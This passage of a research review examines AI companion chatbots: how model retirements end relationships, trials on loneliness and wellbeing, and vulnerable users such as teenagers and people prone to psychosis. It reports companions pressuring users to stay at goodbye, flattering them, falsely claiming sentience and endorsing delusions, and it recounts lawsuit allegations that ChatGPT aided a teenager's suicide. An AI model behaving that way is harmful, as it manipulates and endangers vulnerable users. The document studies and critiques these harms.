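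Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that users who had ended the relationship themselves felt more closure than those whose companion a company had changed or removed. Some of this difference probably arises because people who are ready to delete a companion may already care about it less. Leaving by choice can still be painful. One married man deleted a role-play app because it was taking up too much of his time and thoughts, then wrote that he felt empty and broken.

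Safety measures can take away this control too. When Character.AI stopped minors from having open-ended chats, some users called the change "absolute hell". The ban may still have been right, because a person can grieve for something that was harming them. But a company removing a risky product should expect some of its most vulnerable users to need help that week.

### Proposals for better endings

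Knox and colleagues make several recommendations about endings, which they describe as preliminary. The simplest is that a companion should respond supportively when a user wants to go. It is also the only one with experimental support. De Freitas and colleagues used a neutral goodbye as the comparison in their experiments, and people who received it left sooner. The researchers didn't ask how anyone felt the next day or test it on people with a long attachment. But a neutral goodbye has no downside for the user, so developers have little reason to wait for more evidence.

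Knox and colleagues want companies to publish a closure plan when they launch a product, so that users know before they become attached that it may end. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025), a study of reactions in the first 48 hours after GPT-4o's removal, also recommends that companies clearly announce retirement dates. Nobody has tested how much notice helps. A month's notice would give people time to save their conversations and tell a friend what was happening. It might also make their sadness start sooner, as seemed to happen in the last week of the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

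Letting users export their history with a companion is another untested proposal. Knox and colleagues suggest keeping a service open until users can download their data or find an alternative, and storing companions in formats that other products can read. They also suggest insurance to keep servers running, or a commitment to hand the service to a caretaker. A transcript would let someone keep the conversations that helped them through a divorce. But another model given it may sound wrong, and the user could fall into the cycle of repairs that Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe. The transcript may work better as a keepsake than as a way to bring the companion back.

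A gradual transition would keep the old and new models available together for a while. This happened by accident when GPT-4o returned in August 2025, but we can't learn much from that case about whether overlap reduces grief, because there was no comparison group and the company had already removed the model once. Overlap also prolongs the risk to users when the old model is unsafe. A company that withdraws a model because it encourages delusions can't reasonably keep it running for another three months to make the parting easier.

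Knox and colleagues also propose that the companion could end the relationship, by growing more independent or reaching the end of its story. They cite some Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the 1990s, which found a partner and moved away after the owner had raised them well. Poonsiriwong and colleagues designed a cloud-shaped companion with a limited lifespan that the user knows about from the start. They offer it as a starting point for discussion and note that no major platform has deliberately designed such an ending.

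A scripted departure could spare the user the guilt of leaving. But a chatbot that says it is going off to explore the world makes another false claim about its inner life, and a user who believed it might feel rejected. The cloud avoids most of this problem because its user knows about the ending in advance. Attached users may still demand an extension, and a company that charges by subscription would be tempted to sell them one.

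Companies that regularly retire models could test several of these ideas at little cost. They could give randomly chosen groups of users different lengths of notice, or let some of them export their data first, and ask everyone a month later how they were coping.

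## What months of use do to loneliness and wellbeing

A chatbot can ease someone's loneliness for an evening without making them less lonely months later. Researchers have studied both effects, over periods from 15 minutes to a year. They have compared chatbots with talking to a stranger, keeping a journal, playing word games and doing nothing. Many of the apparent disagreements in their findings come from these differences in study length and comparison.

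### Relief after a conversation

The most direct evidence of relief from loneliness comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). In April 2023, the researchers had people spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Some people talked to a chatbot that claimed to be human, and the researchers analysed those who believed it. Everyone rated their loneliness at that moment on a 100-point scale, before and after.

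| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatbot they took for a human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as a human stranger did. The paper also concludes that the chatbot worked better than YouTube, but this is less certain. Its advantage was 3.7 points, and the published figures imply a standard error of about 2.4, so the difference could be due to chance.

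A year later, the researchers ran a week-long experiment. The 314 people who finished in the chatbot group talked for 15 minutes a day to a GPT-4 companion that remembered earlier conversations. The 362 who finished in the control group only reported how lonely they felt. In the chatbot group, loneliness fell during every daily session, by an average of 5.9 points (0.20 standard deviations, a small effect). Loneliness ratings after the chat were also about 5.5 points lower than the control group's. More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23% versus 14%), but the results were similar when the researchers included the dropouts.

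Most of this relief seems to have worn off by the next day. If the seven drops of 5.9 points had lasted, they would have added up to 41, more than the group's average loneliness before a chat. Instead, ratings fell by about 0.9 points a day in the chatbot group and 1.4 in the control group, which never used the chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people may have found the daily check-ins themselves supportive. The experiment shows that a companion can provide relief seven days in a row, but not that a week of relief makes people less lonely in general.

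Another of their experiments, with 1,381 people, tested which kinds of chatbot reduce loneliness. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points after 15 minutes with the companion and by 2.1 points with a formal assistant told not to respond emotionally. It did not fall with a chatbot that could only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. People felt much more heard by the companion (70.6 out of 100) than by the formal assistant (24.9), and feeling heard accounted for more of the difference in relief than how competent the chatbots seemed. ChatGPT and Claude are much friendlier than the formal assistant, so their effect on a lonely user may be closer to the companion's.

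### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of 981 people by MIT and OpenAI. Shi's team later used the trial's data to study whom people would choose to confide in. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. According to OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), loneliness was scored from 1 to 4, and dependence and problematic use from 1 to 5.

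None of the assigned conditions had a statistically significant effect on these outcomes. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. The first version of the paper instead reported that voice chatbots initially seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, that this advantage faded with heavy use, and that personal topics slightly increased loneliness. Articles based on that version can therefore contradict the current one.

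Since every participant had a chatbot, the trial can't show whether people would have been less lonely without one. It also can't show that heavy use made people lonelier, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond the required five minutes a day.

Suppose a participant's flatmate moves out in the second week. She has nobody to eat with, so she starts talking to ChatGPT for an hour every evening, and at the end of the month she reports being lonelier. Her flatmate's departure could explain both the chatting and the loneliness. Adjusting for her loneliness on the first day wouldn't account for this, because her flatmate hadn't left yet. The chatting may also have made her lonelier, for instance if it replaced her evening call to her brother. Her usage records and questionnaires would look the same either way.

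Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning the amount of use, with some people limited to five minutes a day and others asked to talk for an hour. Without random assignment, a steady rise in loneliness from light to heavy users is ambiguous, because it would also appear if lonelier people talked to the chatbot more.

### A supportive chatbot against a stranger

A trial at the University of British Columbia gave people a human alternative to a chatbot for long enough to measure lasting effects on loneliness. Li explains in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* that researchers already knew brief chats could help immediately, but not whether daily chats reduced loneliness over time.

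UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports a two-week experiment with 296 first-semester students. Researchers randomly assigned each student one of three daily activities: texting another first-year student they didn't know, chatting with "Sam", a chatbot designed as an ideal supportive friend, or writing one sentence in a journal. The students completed a standard loneliness questionnaire before the study and again on day 15.

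Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted another student and by about 2% in both the chatbot and journal groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Students who chatted with Sam, the chatbot, reported less negative feeling afterward than those who wrote in the journal, but this didn't make them less lonely two weeks later.

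Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners, so a lack of empathy can't explain the result. Li's team suggests that the students needed to give support as well as receive it, since they were more likely to respond in kind to a person than to Sam. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't vary how much support students could give. A fellow student might also help in ways unrelated to the quality of the messages, such as by suggesting lunch or knowing someone on the same course. Students paired with a person were the most likely to keep up the routine after the study ended.

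*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* raises two objections to the comparison. The human pairs had already met briefly in person, and Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations. The first objection seems more serious, because even a short meeting can turn a stranger into an acquaintance. Better memory might have made Sam more useful, but in the Google DeepMind trial it did not make people feel closer to their chatbot.

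The students also had little contact. PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* reports that those in the chatbot and human groups exchanged an average of eight to ten messages a day. The benefit of human contact is more impressive because it took so few messages. But we can infer less about how spending three hours a night with a companion chatbot might help or harm someone. The researchers say the study does not show that chatbots are harmful.

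*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people to spend 21 days either using a companion chatbot or playing word games, and also found no significant overall difference in their social health, loneliness or relationships. People who saw the chatbot as more human reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends. The researchers did not assign people to see it that way, so this finding has the same weakness as the one about heavy use in Fang's trial. The UK trial by Kirk and colleagues likewise found that people's average emotional health was no different after a month with a warm model than after a month with a cold one.

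### Following people for a year

*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the field, points out that few studies have followed users for more than a few weeks. The longer studies have had to observe people rather than assign them to use a chatbot.

Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*. Over 12 months, 2,149 people completed at least one of four surveys, and 979 completed all four, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026). In each survey, roughly 26–30% had used chatbots socially in the previous four months, which included asking for advice on life decisions. The study compared earlier and later answers and had no control group.

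People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more in the next. People whose use had increased also tended to feel more isolated four months later. This suggests that loneliness and chatbot use each increase the other.

But the second half of the loop, in which chatbot use predicts loneliness, appeared only when the researchers used a single question about emotional isolation. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. Folk and Dunn urge caution and call their analyses exploratory.

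Repeated surveys help with self-selection because they show what changed first, but they can't remove it entirely. Someone whose friendships are slowly fading may start using a chatbot in March and feel more isolated by July, but might have felt just as isolated without it. The researchers allowed for major events such as a breakup or a move, but a gradual loss of friends may not count as one.

### Replika users before and after

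In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied more committed users. They collected the Reddit histories of people who had written phrases such as "my Replika", covering the year before and the year after each person's first post in a Replika community. They matched 1,984 of these people with three groups of Reddit users who had similar posting habits, vocabulary and signs of distress beforehand. One group discussed general-purpose chatbots, another discussed voice assistants such as Alexa, and the third did not post about AI assistants. The researchers used software to classify the language in everyone's posts.

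The table shows how Replika users' language differed from each comparison group's afterwards.

| Language in posts | Compared with users of general-purpose chatbots | Compared with voice-assistant users | Compared with people not posting about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +91% | +106% | +63% |
| Suicidal thoughts | +52% | +28% | +38% |
| Depression | +6% | No clear difference | +15% |
| Interpersonal focus | +10% | +13% | +13% |

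These percentages are relative, and lonely posts are uncommon. The researchers also used a method called *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change among Replika users:

effect = (Replika users after − before) − (comparison users after − before)

By this method, relative to each comparison group, the share of posts expressing loneliness rose by only about half a percentage point, and the share expressing suicidal thoughts rose by 0.6 to 1.4 points. Even a small increase in suicidal thinking would matter a great deal if companions caused it.

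There are several reasons to doubt that they did. In the paper's table of average changes, loneliness barely rose among Replika users (+0.03) but fell in all three comparison groups (by between 0.30 and 0.47), so most of the gap came from the comparison groups writing less about loneliness. Matching alone could produce such a fall. To match the Replika users, people in the comparison groups had to have written an unusual amount about loneliness in the first year, and people chosen at an unusually bad time tend to return towards their normal level.

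It is also uncertain when each person began using Replika, because their first post about it may have come long after. The posts that identified these users ran from January 2023 to February 2025, a period that included Replika's removal of erotic role-play. Some of the users' distress may have come from losing the companion they knew, and the comparison groups had no equivalent loss.

The classifiers were about 90% accurate on test posts. But if one post in 100 expresses loneliness, a classifier with that accuracy will wrongly flag about 11 ordinary posts for every lonely one it catches. These errors would cancel out between groups only if they were equally common in each, and people who write about companionship may use more of the words that trigger them.

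Interviews with 18 companion users better show how help and harm can coexist. Some used the chatbot to practise conversations and became more confident with people, while others began to neglect friends or family. One man whose girlfriend had died chose a Character.AI chatbot of a celebrity who reminded him of her, and told it everything. A chatbot might comfort him for months, but his posts might still show more grief than other people's because of the death.

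Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* says the study shows that companions can pull users away from important human relationships. Some interviewees said this had happened to them, but the Reddit data can't show that companions caused it. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out the effects of other events in users' lives.

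### Chatbots built for treatment

The results look better for chatbots that clinicians design and supervise. In 2025, Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a trial in *NEJM AI* of Therabot, a generative chatbot trained on expert-written therapy dialogues. They recruited 210 adults with significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. Half could use Therabot for four weeks, while the others joined a waiting list.

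After four weeks, scores on a standard 27-point questionnaire had fallen by 6.1 points among participants with depression in the Therabot group and by 2.6 among those in the waiting-list group. By eight weeks they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points, so the advantage lasted for at least a month after the treatment period. Anxiety and concerns about eating and weight also improved more with Therabot. Participants used it for an average of just over six hours in total, and rated their working relationship with it about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a human therapist.

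Therabot had a different purpose from Sam or Replika. It used techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change patterns of thought and behaviour, and the researchers judged it by whether symptoms improved. A companion app can make money when its users keep talking, whether or not they get better. If a depressed man says he spent all day in bed, a companion may offer sympathy, while a therapy chatbot should also help him plan to walk to the shop tomorrow.

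The trial also had far more oversight. Staff read the conversations and stepped in 15 times over participants' safety, for example when someone expressed suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something inappropriate that Therabot had written, such as medical advice. The trial therefore tested Therabot together with its supervisors, which matters to anyone who wants to offer the chatbot to a million people without staff.

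The trial's main weakness is that people on the waiting list knew they were getting nothing. In the UBC trial, a one-sentence journal produced the same 2% improvement in loneliness as the chatbot Sam. If Li's team had looked only at the students using Sam, they might have credited the chatbot with that improvement. A trial comparing Therabot with ChatGPT, with the same staff monitoring both, would show how much the clinical design adds. Depression and loneliness are also different problems, so someone may recover from depression enough to go back to work and still have nobody to see at the weekend.

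### Whether heavy use is an addiction

Shen and colleagues, who studied Reddit posts, call some chatbot use an addiction, but other psychologists think the evidence is too weak. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, covers their critical review of 12 studies, published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. The reviewers accept that people form personally meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but conclude that the studies do not show either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They describe people's involvement as spanning a wide spectrum.

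On attachment, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* argues the opposite, that companions provide a "safe haven" (the comfort an attached person seeks when distressed), and it cites the experiments on loneliness as support. But relief from loneliness is weak evidence of attachment, because people can get it from things they aren't attached to. In the first experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, participants felt less lonely after 15 minutes with a chatbot they had never used before. It would be stronger evidence if distressed users sought out one particular companion and an equally kind replacement didn't comfort them. Some users who mourned GPT-4o seem to have felt this way, but nobody has measured how many users do.

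The World Health Organization's definition of gaming disorder is a rough guide to what researchers would need to show to establish addiction. A person with the disorder has lost control over gaming, puts it ahead of other interests and daily activities, and continues despite harm. The pattern must seriously impair their life and has normally lasted at least 12 months. Fang's trial lasted four weeks and measured problematic use with a questionnaire, which can't establish any of this. The Reddit accounts describe people who seem to meet several of the criteria, but nobody examined those people.

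Researchers would also need to show that the addiction is distinct from other problems. Someone who stays up until 4 a.m. writing adventures with a chatbot may have much the same problem as someone who stays up playing an online game. Another person may talk to a companion chatbot all day because depression has made everything else feel impossible.

The right help depends on which of these is true. Someone who has lost control over role-play may benefit from deleting the app, but a widow who talks to a chatbot for five hours a day because nobody visits would lose her only company if she deleted it. Both can be in trouble without a diagnosis, and the term "overreliance" covers both without assuming a cause.

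### How relief can leave people just as lonely

The short and long studies measured different kinds of loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt at that moment, while the UBC questionnaire asked more generally about feeling left out or lacking companionship. A student who has just had a kind reply from Sam can truthfully report feeling better, then report two weeks later that she still has nobody to eat lunch with. If the relief fades overnight, she could feel better every evening and still give the same answers on the questionnaire.

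The long-term result could be worse than that if time with a chatbot replaces time with people, an effect called *displacement*. The best evidence for it is a Stanford-led experiment in which regular users gave up AI assistants for two weeks (Dolan, 2026, *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*). They felt less lonely and interacted with more people in person, even though most had used AI mainly for everyday work tasks.

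If this result holds up, emotional conversations may not be the main reason users spend less time with other people. Someone without ChatGPT may have to ask a colleague how to fix a spreadsheet, and the two may end up having coffee. However, participants knew they were taking a break, and some may have expected it to make them more sociable. The break also lasted only two weeks, so it may still have felt novel.

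The trials that gave people a chatbot did not show the opposite effect. The UBC students with Sam and the people in the word-game trial became no lonelier than their comparison groups. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people with a sycophantic chatbot spent no less time with others. These trials may have added too little chatbot use to displace anything, whereas the Stanford participants gave up an established habit. PsyPost's *The hidden cost of artificial empathy* covers a study with mixed results, which associated social chatbots with better psychological wellbeing but worse social wellbeing.

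Folk and Dunn directly observed *selection*, the tendency of lonely people to use chatbots more. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports low wellbeing among people with few friends who seek support from AI companions, and selection may contribute to this result.

A chatbot could seem helpful at first because it is new. In the week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, loneliness dropped most on the first day, but the drops on the other six days were similar in size, so novelty explains some but not all of the early relief. The extra boost to mood from Kirk's warm models, however, shrank over a month.

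The studies differ in which of these explanations they can test:

| Study | Selection | Displacement | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, one week | Largely removed by random assignment, despite uneven dropout | Not tested | Tested for one week |
| Fang and colleagues, assigned conditions | Removed | Measured socialising, but had no group without a chatbot | Four weeks may be too short |
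| Fang and colleagues, amount of use | Not removed | Can't separate it from selection | Can't separate it from selection |
| UBC | Removed | Tested only for a few messages a day | Two weeks may be too short |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | Removed for the overall result | Measured effects on relationships | Three weeks may be too short |
| *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* | Reduced by tracking what changed first | Measured social connection, not time with people | Long enough, but mixes new and established users |
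| Yuan and colleagues | Reduced by matching | Interviews only, since Reddit activity can't show time with people | Long enough, but the date of first use is uncertain |

The randomised trials handle selection best but last only a few weeks, while the year-long studies can't fully remove it. A trial that randomly assigned people to months with or without a chatbot, and recorded whom they saw, could test all three explanations. The results might depend heavily on whom it recruited. University students are surrounded by potential friends, and Elizabeth Dunn, who also worked on the UBC trial, suggests that AI companions could be more valuable to isolated people, such as older adults. For someone who can't leave the house and gets no calls, relief that lasts only an evening may still be worth having every day.

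## Which users are more vulnerable, and why

A chatbot's design can affect users differently depending on their circumstances, including how isolated they are. A chatbot that answers at 3 a.m. is convenient for a night-shift nurse with a large family, but it may become the only company for someone who has just moved to a city where they know nobody.

Isolated or ill users often fare worse than others, but they would probably fare worse without a chatbot too, so their outcomes alone don't show that a design harms them more. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign users to different designs and check whether the design makes a bigger difference to vulnerable users than to others. Few have done this, so the evidence is clearer about which users fare worse than about why.

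### People with few human ties

The most detailed evidence on isolated users comes from *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University survey of 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. According to the final version, later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, 237 participants donated chat histories, although Stanford HAI's summary gives 244.

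Only 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with the chatbot they used most. Participants sought emotional or social support in 80.3% of the donated sessions, and 68.0% of those sessions contained romantic or intimate role-play. Some of the support-seeking was probably part of a role-play story, and donors chose which chats to share. Still, a company that asked new users why they came would miss most of the companionship use.

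The researchers measured each person's network by asking how many relatives and friends they could talk to about private matters. People with smaller networks disclosed more to chatbots. They were also slightly more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using them, by about three percentage points for each standard deviation decrease in network size. Non-binary users were 18 percentage points more likely than women to name companionship, but the sample included only about 58 of them. Single people were less likely to name companionship than people in relationships, so being single is a poor sign of isolation.

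Companionship use went with lower wellbeing however the researchers identified it. Other results depended on the measure:

| How researchers identified companionship use | Association with wellbeing | Stronger with intense use? | Stronger with more disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reason given in the survey | −0.48 | Yes | Yes |
| Participants' own descriptions | −0.32 | No | No |
| Share of donated sessions | −0.27 | No | No usable result |

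The findings about intensity and disclosure therefore rest on the roughly 133 people who named companionship as their main reason. For them, the gap in wellbeing compared with other users was:

gap = −0.28 − 0.38 × disclosure

Disclosure is measured here in standard deviations from the average. The gap was −0.66 for people who disclosed one standard deviation more than average and +0.10 for those who disclosed one standard deviation less. In human relationships, people who confide more usually feel better. But 60.8% of the most revealing conversations concerned emotional distress and 18.0% concerned suicidal thoughts, so these users may have felt worse because of the troubles they were describing.

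Stanford HAI also reports that intense use went with poor wellbeing among people with small networks. The final paper's coefficients don't support this:

association between intensity and wellbeing = 0.25 − 0.11 × network size

The association between intensity of use and wellbeing is +0.36 for people with small networks and +0.14 for those with large ones, with network size also measured in standard deviations from the average. Intense users reported higher wellbeing in both groups, perhaps because the intensity scale counted emotional connection as well as time, so contented users scored highly. Zhang and colleagues interpret the same result as a sign that heavy use may weaken the benefit of having friends.

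The link between using AI for companionship and low wellbeing was about the same whatever the size of a person's social network (p = 0.51 for the difference). For people without friends, AI companions didn't seem to make up for the lack or to do extra harm.

All of this is correlational, and the distress may have come first. A follow-up by much of the same team, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), gives a little evidence about the order of events. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were still heavily engaged spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. Multiplying these two associations gives a tiny indirect link between engagement and wellbeing, about −0.02 standard deviations (−0.17 × 0.14). The researchers measured time with others only in the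 second survey, so low wellbeing could have caused the withdrawal. Nearly 63% of the original participants did not return, and those who had started out happier or used chatbots more intensively were more likely to drop out.

### People who have no other support

Some people have friends but can't get the kind of help they need. Vecchione and colleagues followed 18 participants over six months. One couldn't pay $200 for therapy and found even an online service's reduced rate too high. Another had struggled to find a therapist after moving to the United States. Others had people to talk to but didn't want to be the friend who always has problems.

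Participants used chatbots heavily at times, with diary sessions lasting from 15 minutes to four hours. One man who cut back after using a chatbot for several hours at a stretch noticed what he called withdrawal. Many already knew about flattery, dependence and the lack of privacy. Some set themselves time limits or told their chatbots to stop flattering them. They kept using the chatbots because stopping would have meant losing support they couldn't replace.

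Vecchione and colleagues argue that users face a "structurally unfair tradeoff" in which they accept the risks because they lack other care, while companies profit from engagement and owe users none of a therapist's duties. A warning label would do little for these users because they need alternatives more than information.

If an adult knowingly accepts a risk in return for real help, the company may still have wronged them if it could have removed the risk and kept the benefit. This holds even if the user would be worse off without the product. A town's only pharmacy may not sell contaminated medicine just because its customers have nowhere else to go. A company could probably remove flattery, and pressure to stay when users say goodbye, without losing the benefit. Constant availability is harder to remove because it is much of what these users came for.

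The study can't establish what companies were optimising for, because participants and researchers mostly inferred this from the chatbots' behaviour. The researchers also screened out anyone in acute distress, the people with the most to gain or lose.

### Adolescents

Teenagers learn to handle conflict and rejection largely through friendships with people who can get bored, hurt or angry. A chatbot that never reacts in these ways gives them less practice. Sensitivity to reward and social approval also rises around puberty, while the capacity for planning and restraint keeps maturing into the twenties. A warm, approving chatbot may therefore be more rewarding to a 14-year-old than to an adult, and harder to stop using. Teenagers also have fewer past relationships to compare it with, so they might think it normal when a chatbot character acts jealous.

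In 2025, the psychologist Pilyoung Kim and colleagues showed 284 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 15 two chatbot conversations about an everyday social problem. In one, the chatbot talked like a friend, and in the other it was open about being a machine. The children more often preferred the friendly version and felt closer to it, though they found it no more helpful. Children who preferred it tended to have worse relationships with family and peers, and more stress and anxiety. This suggests that friendliness appeals most to the children who most need a friend, but the experiment measured only their first impressions.

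There is little evidence on how chatbot use affects teenagers later. Both Stanford studies excluded under-18s, and the UBC trial enrolled university students. Of the teenagers in Common Sense Media's 2025 survey who had used AI companions, broadly defined, about a third had discussed something serious with one instead of a person, but 80% spent more time with real friends than with AI companions. In RAND's earlier survey, about 93% of the young people who had asked AI for mental health advice found it helpful. This counts in chatbots' favour, although people also rate flattering advice highly. Nobody yet knows whether confiding in a chatbot for a year at 13 changes how a person makes friends at 16. Namvarpour and colleagues found that some teenagers' posts expressed a feeling that the chatbot gives something back, but whether this feeling affects later friendships is also unknown.

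### Two lawsuits over teenagers' deaths

Two American families each allege that particular chatbot design features were to blame for a teenager's suicide. No court has ruled that a chatbot caused either death.

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, in federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died that February after months of conversations with Character.AI characters. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, she alleged that Character Technologies had made its characters seem like real people, let them pose as a therapist and a lover, exposed a child to sexual conversations, and launched Character.AI without adequate protection for minors.

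The company expressed its condolences and pointed to new safety measures, including a pop-up that directs users to a suicide prevention line. In court it argued that the US Constitution protects the chatbot's words as free speech. The judge let most of the case go ahead in May 2025, and in January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, which leaves the claims about design untested at trial. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* discusses the case and plaintiffs' wider argument that Section 230, which shields online platforms from liability for what others post, does not cover human-like design, memory or features that prolong use.

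*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns a general-purpose assistant. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died on 11 April 2025. In their *First Amended Complaint*, his parents blame five features of GPT-4o:

- memory that stored intimate details
- a human-like show of empathy
- sycophancy
- a habit of prolonging conversations
- round-the-clock availability that could replace other people

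They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his harmful thoughts, gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from letting his family find out, and told him it knew him better than his brother did. They also say OpenAI weakened its rules on self-harm. ChatGPT had once refused to discuss the subject, but according to the complaint, from May 2024 OpenAI instructed it to let users feel heard and not to end the conversation.

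According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI published a blog post on 26 August 2025, the day the family sued, about safeguards it hoped to improve, including easier access to emergency services. In the post, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. In its formal answer to the suit that November, the company denied causing Adam's death. It said he had been having suicidal thoughts for years, that he had broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

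Many of these claims are compatible, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still write something dangerous in another message. The dispute over cause is harder to settle. The Raines say their son went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April, after OpenAI relaxed its rules again in February. His worsening state could also have caused the increase.

The case is still open. In early 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped it with about a dozen others so that they could share evidence and legal rulings, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). A different judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). More families have since sued, including the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from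 Lebanon. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (1 December 2026) described relatives still waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible.

### People prone to psychosis or in suicidal crisis

For someone prone to psychosis, the main danger is a chatbot that endorses a delusion. A chatbot's claims about itself may add to this danger. Vecchione and colleagues cite research on harmful conversations in which chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in more than a fifth of messages. A man who already suspects that hidden minds are contacting him may take such a claim as proof.

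The evidence that chatbots make psychosis worse comes mostly from case reports and lawsuits, such as one by a Californian with bipolar disorder who says ChatGPT worsened his delusions (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). In a more systematic study, Danish psychiatrists led by Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found a few dozen whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. The true number is probably higher because many clinicians never ask about chatbots, but the records can't establish that chatbots caused the harm.

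Even rare problems affect many people when a product has hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The figures include everyone who brought these problems to ChatGPT, whether or not ChatGPT affected them.

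In a 2024 paper, Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford reported that 30 of the 1,006 student Replika users they surveyed (3%) credited the chatbot with halting their suicidal thoughts. This deserves weight, since someone who would never phone a helpline might still open an app. But the survey had no comparison group, and people often recover from a suicidal crisis without a chatbot. It also couldn't include anyone who had died, and may have missed users who left Replika because it made them feel worse. We can't tell from the survey whether companion chatbots prevent more deaths than they contribute to.

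### Anxious attachment and grief

People with an *anxious attachment* style fear being abandoned and often seek reassurance that they are loved. A partner eventually tires of answering the same question, which can be painful but also limits how often the person asks. A chatbot will answer it 40 times a night, and because each answer brings relief, the user may never learn to tolerate the doubt. Vecchione and colleagues cite a theoretical paper that makes a similar argument about anxiety disorders and obsessive-compulsive disorder. One of their participants said her chatbot encouraged her to dissect every conversation when she could have moved on.

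Direct evidence that people who are anxious about being left are more vulnerable is weak. In the first version of the trial report by Fang and colleagues, participants with a stronger tendency to become attached to people tended to be lonelier after four weeks of ChatGPT use. But that analysis was exploratory, and a tendency to become attached is not the same as anxiety about being left. *Living with AI Companions*, by Zhang and colleagues, lists attachment style and earlier mental health among the factors researchers still need to examine.

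Grieving people may want a chatbot to listen, or to imitate the person who died. In 2023, Anna Xygkou and colleagues interviewed ten mourners who had used chatbots, and most said the chatbots had helped, for instance by letting them say things they had left unsaid. A study of ten volunteers can't show how often using a chatbot this way goes badly. Memory and a convincing personality make the imitation comforting, but they could also make it harder for a widow to accept that she can no longer talk to her husband. If the company then changes the model, she may feel that she has lost him again.

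### Protecting people the system can't identify

A chatbot often can't tell which of its users are vulnerable. A grieving man may ask only for a recipe his wife used to make. Users may not notice a change in themselves either. One participant in a study by Vecchione and colleagues realised how personal her use had become only when she wondered why a conversation had upset her so much. Another thought her chatbot's flattery could easily have drawn her in if she had been in a worse state. In *Living with AI Companions*, people who used chatbots intensively at the start used them more for companionship a year later, whatever their original reason.

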